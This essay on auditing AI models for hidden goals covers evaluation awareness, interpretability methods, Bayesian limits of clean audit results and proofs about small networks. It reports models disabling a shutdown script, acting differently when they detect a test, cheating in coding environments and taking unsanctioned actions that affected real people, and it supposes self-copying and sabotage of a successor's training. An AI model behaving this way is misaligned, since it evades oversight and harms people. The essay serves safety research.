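By November, such analysis had become part of an automated audit. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more for evaluation awareness meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of transcripts scored that high, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models.

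But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior. The direction of the change isn't obvious either. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* describes a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a model's reasoning about being in a test reduced its covert actions. In 2026, however, DeepMind researchers found that Gemini took more unethical actions when it interpreted a scenario as a puzzle or a hacking exercise. So an auditor who knows only that a model noticed the test can't tell whether it usually behaves better or worse than it did there.

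### The case for working model by model

In December 2025, Smith and colleagues explained why their team had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. Sparse autoencoders still left large errors. Ablation results were hard to interpret because other parts of a network compensate for the ones removed, as GPT-2's backup heads do. Newer models were even harder to analyze because they use tools and long chains of reasoning. Methods for building interpretable models showed no sign of becoming efficient enough for the largest ones.

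The team now recommends measuring progress on *proxy tasks*, which researchers can test today as stand-ins for a larger safety goal. It had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reproduce activations, without learning much about whether the autoencoders were useful. It learned more from proxy tasks. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built on sparse features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but tests showed that most of the time they did not.

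An audit can sometimes explain a worrying behavior without using internal methods. Researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. They read the model's reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions were the cause. They tested this by changing the prompt to make clear that shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied.

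One commenter on Smith and colleagues' post objected that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would be useful, especially not within ten years. The team agrees that some researchers should pursue basic science, but thinks the field already does more of it than its value justifies, because researchers enjoy it. Another commenter replied that most progress in the world comes from incremental work.

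Medicine seems to support auditing, since a doctor can find a tumor in one patient without a theory that predicts who will get tumors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has used the phrase "MRI for AI" to describe what interpretability might achieve. Mechanics also inspect individual aircraft for cracks and ground the ones that have them.

But these inspections depend on a lot of general knowledge. A radiologist can recognize a tumor because healthy organs look much the same from person to person. Aircraft mechanics know where to look because engineers have studied how metal weakens and have tested the design. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, shows what can happen without that knowledge. After one broke up in flight in January 1954, engineers examined the others, made many modifications and returned them to service in March. About two weeks later, another broke up.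 Investigators then repeatedly pressurized a fuselage in a water tank until it failed, which showed that the cabin was wearing out much faster than its designers had expected.

### What a clean result is worth

The number of problems an auditing method would miss matters a great deal when an audit finds nothing, but not when it finds a problem, which researchers can often confirm by intervention.

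Suppose that 10 percent of models of some kind have a hidden goal, and that an audit finds it 80 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the probability that the model has a hidden goal is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9} \approx 0.02$$

If the audit finds only 20 percent of hidden goals, the probability that the model has one is still 8 percent after a clean result, only slightly lower than before the audit.

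Rare behavior is difficult to rule out even when the model isn't hiding anything. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks, an auditor who runs 1,000 of them has about a 90 percent chance of missing it. Examining the model's internals could reveal the mechanism before it causes harm, but only if researchers can recognize it.

Finding a tendency also doesn't show how serious it is. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the model's cybersecurity safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic had already reported that the model could be reckless but rated the alignment risk from Fable 5, the same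 model with stronger safeguards, as very low. For the next version, Anthropic raised the rating to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

### How a general claim comes back in

An auditor can't learn how often a method misses hidden goals by testing it on the model being audited, because nobody knows whether that model has one. The auditor has to measure the miss rate on other models, such as those in auditing games, and assume that the method works about as well on the new one, which is a general claim about a class of networks. If that assumption is wrong, the audit may still produce a reassuring result.

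There are at least two reasons to doubt that auditing each model can replace a general theory. First, a planted goal may be easier or harder to find than one that arises in ordinary training. Smith and colleagues warn that models built to have a particular flaw are so artificial that their quirks may not generalize. Second, a new version of a model can behave differently from the previous one. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tests in a programming environment that tempts models to cheat. Adding a line saying that the environment measured behavior lowered Fable 5.1's cheating rate only from 57 to 53 percent, but lowered Fable 5.2's from 34 to 7 percent. peralice calls the results tentative, but anyone who had concluded from Fable 5.1 that such a line makes little difference would have been wrong about Fable 5.2.

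Anthropic's own safety argument doesn't rest on audits alone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives four reasons to think that its models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affects their behavior everywhere:

- its experience with earlier models;
- its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial;
- the way it trained the models in question;
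- its alignment assessment of those models.

Only the last is an audit. The first assumes that new models resemble old ones, and the report acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Anthropic also reasons from one model to another in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, noting that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5 and shows no new concerning alignment properties. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic decides whether a slightly better model crosses a risk threshold on "vibes", but tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk from Mythos 5.2 is still low.

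Comparing models also saves work. If nothing learned from one model applied to another, auditors would have to validate their methods from scratch for every release, and they could do that only by studying other models.

### Proofs about a single network

A mathematical proof could avoid missing flaws, because it has to account for every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers that receive four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks had one attention head and no MLP layer.

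We could prove exactly how accurate such a network is by running it on all $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, but a language model has far too many inputs for this. Gross and colleagues used an explanation of the network to shorten the proof. They found that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so 50 gets about 41 times as much as 47. The order of the numbers makes almost no difference.

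The proof treats whatever this explanation leaves out as if it always had the worst possible effect, so the explanation doesn't have to be complete. If the network still gives the right answer, the proof counts that input as correct. This is like an ablation, except that the replacement values are the most harmful ones instead of zeros or averages.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 networks trained from different random seeds. Here are four of them, with the average accuracy that each could prove:

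| Strategy | Approximate number of operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9 percent |
| Separate the network's paths and check a reduced set of cases | 34 million | 95.3 percent |
| Use more of the explanation to avoid most of those cases | 2 million | 70.2 percent |
| The same, without a technique for combining errors more tightly | 2 million | 34.9 percent |

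Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. The second strategy needed about four million times fewer operations than the first, and the accuracy it guaranteed was less than 5 percentage points lower. Shortening the proofs further reduced the guaranteed accuracy much more. The explanation's quality also mattered. Among proofs that relied on the same simplification of the attention head, guarantees tended to be stronger for networks that the simplification described more accurately.

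The main obstacle was small errors that the researchers couldn't explain. A proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign. Ten errors of size 1 could add up to 10, but if their signs are random, the total is typically around 3. In the real networks, errors also multiplied from one step to the next. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified each of the matrices behind the attention pattern, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

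Gross and colleagues proved one general result, that their calculation never overstates the accuracy of a network with this design, and then ran the calculation on each network's weights. If a new network had learned a different algorithm, the calculation would still give a valid guarantee, but probably only of a low accuracy. This is a big advantage over an ordinary audit, where a method that has stopped working can seem to show that the model has no problems.

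Researchers have since applied the approach to other small networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list two further papers, including one by Wu and colleagues on networks that combine elements of a group. The approach is still far from working on commercial language models. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of typical behavior, which would make the task easier but give up the guarantee. They also had an easy property to prove, since it is clear which of four numbers is the largest, while nobody has a comparable formula for whether a model is deceiving someone.

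### Whether to look at mechanisms at all

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that both audits and theories should avoid circuits. They compare neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. They doubt that anyone could explain one of the largest models in a paragraph, since these models take up terabytes. A summary that short would also leave out unusual cases, where many of the dangers are.

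Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to interpretability's poor track record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months studying how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla performs one task, and the components they found did worse when the format of the question changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott concluded that the returns from interpretability were "roughly nonexistent" and that it should get fewer resources. They prefer to work from the top down, by finding patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, then strengthening or weakening those patterns.

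The Sonnet 4.5 audit, later in 2025, is a good reply to the claim about returns, since looking inside the model exposed a failure that ordinary tests had missed. But it also supports the method preferred by those who made the claim. The researchers used one direction in the activations and had a very incomplete understanding of the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better. A more general reply, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, points out that sustained study of attention has led to fundamental improvements in models. That is evidence that looking inside models can be useful, though not that it can certify them as safe.

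Another reply is to settle for less than high reliability. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* accepts that high reliability may be out of reach, but defends interpretability as one safeguard among several. It is useful if it makes different mistakes from behavioral tests. An auditor using two methods that each miss 30 percent of problems would miss 9 percent if the misses were independent, but 30 percent if both methods missed the same ones. Auditors also have to use other models to measure how independent the misses are.

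The argument about unusual cases also applies to top-down methods. A single direction for honesty is an even shorter summary than a circuit, and could miss the same exceptions. Hendrycks and Hiscott still want generalizations, and they quote the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's advice to "find generalizable rules" at the level where a system is most regular. They disagree with circuit researchers about where to look for those rules.

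### Which safety claims an audit can support

How much an audit can establish depends on the claim:

| Claim | Is an audit of this model enough? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model did something dangerous in a test | Yes | Nothing |
| A certain internal direction influences that behavior | Yes, if researchers intervene on it | Nothing, if they have ruled out side effects |
| The model misbehaves in less than 1 percent of tasks like these | Yes, with enough tests | Reason to think it behaves the same way outside tests |
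| The model has no hidden goal | No | Evidence that the method finds such goals in similar models |
| The next version will be as safe | No | Knowledge of what further training changes |
| It is safe to begin a training run | No | A prediction about a model that doesn't exist yet |

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model shortly before release is too late for some of the worst risks, such as a misaligned model copying itself within the company or sabotaging the training of its successor. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees so they can start earlier. Even then, evaluators can audit a model only after training has produced something to examine.

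None of these claims requires a theory of all neural networks, and some of the generalizations they need may not involve circuits. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the AISI test and found that Mythos 5 often decided on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly. An auditor can use that finding to decide what to test in a new model without knowing which mechanism is responsible.

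To interpret a clean result, auditors would need something closer to a middle-range theory of their own methods, one that specifies which kinds of models and hidden goals each method works for. They could develop one by running auditing games on models of different sizes, with goals planted in different ways, and predicting each method's success rate on the next group of models before testing it.
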